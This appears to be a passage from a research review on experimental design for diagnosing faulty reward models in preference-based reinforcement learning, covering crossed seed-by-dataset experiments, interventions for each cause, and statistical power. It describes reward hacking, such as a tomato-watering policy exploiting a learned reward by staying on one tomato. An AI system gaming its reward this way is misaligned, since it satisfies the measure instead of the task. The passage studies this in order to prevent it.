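| Tien and colleagues | Inputs, network size, kind of judge or number of comparisons | Way of recording runs | Accuracy; new policies |
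| Ibarz and colleagues | Whether the reward kept changing | Game and source of labels | Sampler; new policies |
| *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* | Choice of pairs; loss function | Written reward; labels per round | Policies retrained every round |

Verma and Kambhampati measured only the sampler, so their result combines the direct effect of the weights with the effect of different data. McKinney and colleagues trained new policies, but each reward model learned from its own sampler's comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this problem by training every reward model on the same comparisons, but they did not deliberately vary what those comparisons covered.

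An experiment could separate the effect of a reward model's starting weights from the effect of its data by training reward models from several sets of starting weights on each of several datasets with different coverage, then training several new policies on each reward model. None of these experiments did this.

Even a single change can affect two parts of the training process. When Adikari and colleagues removed the initial exploration phase from their method, the policies improved faster at first but ended with lower returns. That phase had supplied both the segments for comparison and the agent's first learning experience, so the lower returns could come from worse comparisons, a worse start for the policy, or both.

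Datasets with the same number of comparisons can differ in coverage. Tien and colleagues' smallest dataset had 780 comparisons, the number of pairs that 40 runs can form, while their largest had 52,326 comparisons among 324 runs. The number of comparisons grew 67-fold, but the number of distinct runs grew only about eightfold. Another dataset of 52,326 comparisons could contain far more varied behaviour.

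### Studies that changed two factors

Some studies have varied two factors together, as Tien and colleagues did with network size and dataset size.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* comes closer to varying two of the suspected causes independently. The experimenters separately replaced the method's reference policy and its special loss function. With the ordinary loss, the policies did worse and were less stable on all four tasks. With the special loss but other ways of choosing pairs, the methods needed more comparisons on every task except traffic. Those methods also differed in other respects, such as using several networks or constraining the policy.

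The tomato-watering task shows how the reference policy and the ordinary loss affect each other. The reference policy watered only three tomatoes, but this was usually enough to win the early comparisons. The loss then raised the rewards along the reference policy's route, so the learned policy followed that route and stopped exploring. Without the reference policy, the comparisons came from the learned policy's own trips to the sprinkler. Trips that passed more tomatoes won, which raised the rewards on that stretch, so the policy again stopped exploring.

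In the reference-policy case, changing the loss function also changed the next round's data. Varying two factors in combination therefore can't fully separate their effects while the loop is still running, so the comparisons have to be held fixed first.

### A crossed experiment

Researchers could first collect several comparison datasets and then leave them unchanged. They would train reward models on every dataset from the same sets of starting weights, freeze those models, and train several new policies against each one. They should control the order of the training examples separately from the starting weights, because a seed that also shuffles the examples has a different effect on each dataset. The policies should all train for the same length of time, with rewards normalised in the same way.

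An invented example shows what this would add. Two ordinary RLHF runs start from different weights and collect different comparisons. New policies earn an average of 80 on the reward from run 1 and 34 on the reward from run 2. The starting weights seem to have made a difference of 46 points. The researchers then swap the datasets and train two more reward models:

| | Weights from run 1 | Weights from run 2 | Average |
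|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from run 1 | 80 | 76 | 78 |
| Comparisons from run 2 | 30 | 34 | 32 |
| Average | 55 | 55 | |

The dataset effect is 78 − 32 = 46 points, and the weights have an average effect of zero. If the weights caused the original difference, they did so almost entirely by changing which comparisons the run collected. In that case, better comparisons would help even if the weights stayed random.

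The weights still matter within each dataset. The run 1 weights are 4 points better on the first dataset and 4 points worse on the second, so the effects cancel in the average. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Here the interaction is 4 − (−4) = 8 points.

Because of the interaction, the direct effect of the weights depends on the dataset. Starting from run 1, swapping the weights first lowers the return from 80 to 76, and swapping the dataset then lowers it to 34. If the dataset is swapped first, the return falls from 80 to 30, and swapping the weights then raises it to 34.

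A seed can have an average effect of zero and still change the return on each dataset. This would happen if two reward models were trained on each of two datasets, with the same two seeds setting their initial weights, and the resulting policies had returns of 80 and 20 for one dataset and 20 and 80 for the other. The average effects of dataset and seed would both be zero, but changing the seed would change the return by 60 points on either dataset. If all four reward models predicted held-out comparisons equally well, this would be a clear case of degeneracy. The spread in returns between reward models trained on the same dataset is therefore more informative than the average effect of a seed.

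Comparing two datasets isn't enough to explain the 46 points, because they may differ in coverage, in the number of wrong labels, or in how many pairs have an obvious winner. To test whether coverage is the cause, researchers would need several datasets with the suspected gap and several without it, matched as closely as possible in other ways.

### An intervention for each cause

The crossed experiment separates the effect of the starting weights from the effect of the data. To test each of the other causes, researchers need to intervene on it separately, then train new policies on the frozen reward.

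| Suspected cause | Change only this | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Use several sets of weights with the same comparisons in the same order | Returns vary no more between reward models than between policies trained on one reward |
| Poor coverage | Replace some familiar segments with segments from the neglected region | New policies fail as often and in the same way |
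| Query rule | Let each rule choose the same number of pairs from one fixed pool | Randomly chosen pairs produce equally good policies |
| Overfitting | Save the reward model at several points in training and give every version the same reward spread | Early and late versions produce equally bad policies |
| Spurious feature | Add pairs in which the feature and success come apart | The reward stops depending on the feature, but policies fail as before |
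| Missing input | Give the reward model that input | Policies do no better |
| Joint training | Train a new reward model from scratch on all the comparisons collected | The old and new rewards produce equally bad policies |
| Limits of the comparisons | Add comparisons that settle what the others leave open, such as clips that end early | Policies do no better |
| Wrong model of judgement | Fit the same labels using regret instead of summed reward | Both rewards produce equally bad policies |

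Coverage is hard to change without also changing how difficult the comparisons are. Adding clumsy segments to a dataset of good running creates many pairs with an obvious winner, which are easier to label. Pairing clumsy segments with one another would keep the choices closer. Researchers should also add the same number of new segments of good running to another copy of the dataset, to check whether any new data would have helped.

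A broader change to the data is less informative. Tien and colleagues compared runs recorded by adding random actions to an expert policy with runs from policies saved at different stages of training. The runs with random actions led to similar or better performance. This suggests that switching to saved policies wouldn't have fixed the failures, but it doesn't test whether a particular missing behaviour caused them.

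The query rule can affect the reward only through the comparisons it selects, so it isn't a competing explanation to coverage. If a rule's advantage disappears once the datasets have equal coverage, the rule probably helped by improving coverage. A fixed pool prevents the policy from changing what the rule can choose, which makes the test cleaner but removes one way a rule might help in practice.

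Existing results can sometimes rule out a cause without another experiment. Tien and colleagues stopped training a reward model when its validation loss hadn't improved for ten passes through the data. The Reacher reward model predicted 95.4% of its training comparisons and 96.6% of the test comparisons correctly, yet the policy trained on it failed. Overfitting to the training comparisons is therefore a poor explanation, because the reward model did at least as well on new comparisons from the same source. The reward model could still have given exaggerated rewards to behaviour outside the data.

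The tomato task supports a similar argument about joint training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* includes an alternative method that learned a reward from scratch. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward counted every step on a tomato square, whereas the ground-truth reward counted only the first visit, and the policy learned to stay on one tomato. The experimenters restarted the reward network from random weights every round and trained it on all the comparisons, so weights left over from early training can't explain the mistake. They attribute it to the reward model confusing being on a tomato square with watering a new one, because runs that visited more tomatoes had always won. The early rounds could still have done harm by limiting which runs the agent recorded.

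### How many runs are enough?

In the repair experiments, each random seed determined the starting weights of the policy and reward model, chance events in the environment, the runs selected for comparison, and the simulated judge's answers. The spread between seeds shows how reliable the whole method is, but not which of these sources caused the variation.

Different levels of the experiment also need separate counts. Suppose returns vary with a standard deviation of 20 between reward models and 10 between policies trained on the same reward. With ten reward models and five policies on each, as in McKinney and colleagues' main experiment, the standard error of the average return is

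√(20²/10 + 10²/50) = 6.5.

Treating all 50 policies as independent would give 3.2, which makes the result look twice as precise as it is. Training 50 policies on each reward model instead of five would lower the correct figure only to 6.3, while training one policy on each of 50 reward models would lower it to 3.2. Measuring how much variation comes from policy training still requires at least two policies per reward model. Similarly, extra reward models can't make up for having only one dataset of each kind.

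Smaller effects take more runs to detect. If independent returns have a standard deviation of 20, an ordinary test at the 5% level needs about 64 runs per group to detect a 10-point difference 80% of the time. It needs about 17 for a 20-point difference and five for a 46-point one. Interactions are harder to detect because they combine the noise of four averages. In the invented example, if policies trained on the same reward had a standard deviation of 6, the 8-point interaction would have a standard error of 5.4 with five policies per reward and 2.7 with 20.

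Small experiments can also miss occasional failures. If one reward model in five produces a failed policy, three runs have a 51% chance of showing no failures. Fourteen runs would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The choice of average matters too. The repair experiments first used three seeds, and the experimenters later added six more, which ran for fewer rounds on most tasks. They followed a 2021 recommendation by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues to report the interquartile mean, which here discards the two best and two worst of the nine runs. This suits skewed results because a few extreme runs can't dominate the average.

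The interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of runs, but those extreme runs may be the most important for studying degeneracy. If seven policies earn 80 and two earn 0, the interquartile mean is 80 and the ordinary mean is about 62. Researchers should report the individual returns and the number of failures alongside any average.

Researchers should also decide in advance when to compare the methods. The repair method's reported wins were significant in at least one round, but not necessarily in all of them. With ten independent rounds and no real difference, a test at the 5% level would find at least one significant difference about 40% of the time. Successive rounds aren't independent, so the real risk is smaller. More reassuringly, from the second round of comparisons onward, the repair method's interquartile mean was at least as high as every alternative's on all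 four tasks.

### What simulated judges leave out

A crossed experiment needs many labels and a known ground truth, so researchers would probably use a program as the judge. If that program follows the Bradley–Terry model, the experiment can't reveal any harm caused by a wrong model of human judgement, and researchers might attribute too much of the problem to the other causes.

Experimenters also choose how noisy the simulated judge is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tested judges who behaved as if the difference between two runs were smaller than it was. Halving the difference turns a judge who is right 90% of the time on a given pair into one who is right 75% of the time. In the tomato task, halving it made the policies worse, while reducing it by about a tenth had no effect. The apparent importance of coverage or starting weights may also depend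 on how reliable the simulated judge is.

Comparing whole runs instead of short segments reduces the mismatch between preference models but makes it harder to work out which steps deserved the reward. In the repair experiments, one label covered 100 steps in the tomato task and 300 in the traffic task. The insulin runs lasted 5,760 steps, so the experimenters had to split them into three parts to avoid running out of memory. A bad reward function learned from such long runs may result from the difficulty of crediting the right steps rather than from poor coverage.

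Language models pose a further problem because the final judge may share the reward model's mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with both a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and a general language model that wasn't. Evaluation with the general model revealed more cases in which further optimisation made the responses worse. A crossed experiment judged only by the larger reward model could therefore miss an error that all the reward models share.

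Human labeling would take less time in this design than it might seem, because people would label each dataset only once, however many reward models were trained on it. Eight datasets of 2,000 comparisons would take 13 to 22 hours at the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues reported. Adikari and colleagues collected 200 comparisons from each of two people in under half an hour per person, although the judges were the researchers themselves, who knew the task well. Training the policies would take most of the resources. Ten reward models per dataset and two policies per reward model would require 160 policies, and without a known ground truth, people would also have to compare the policies.
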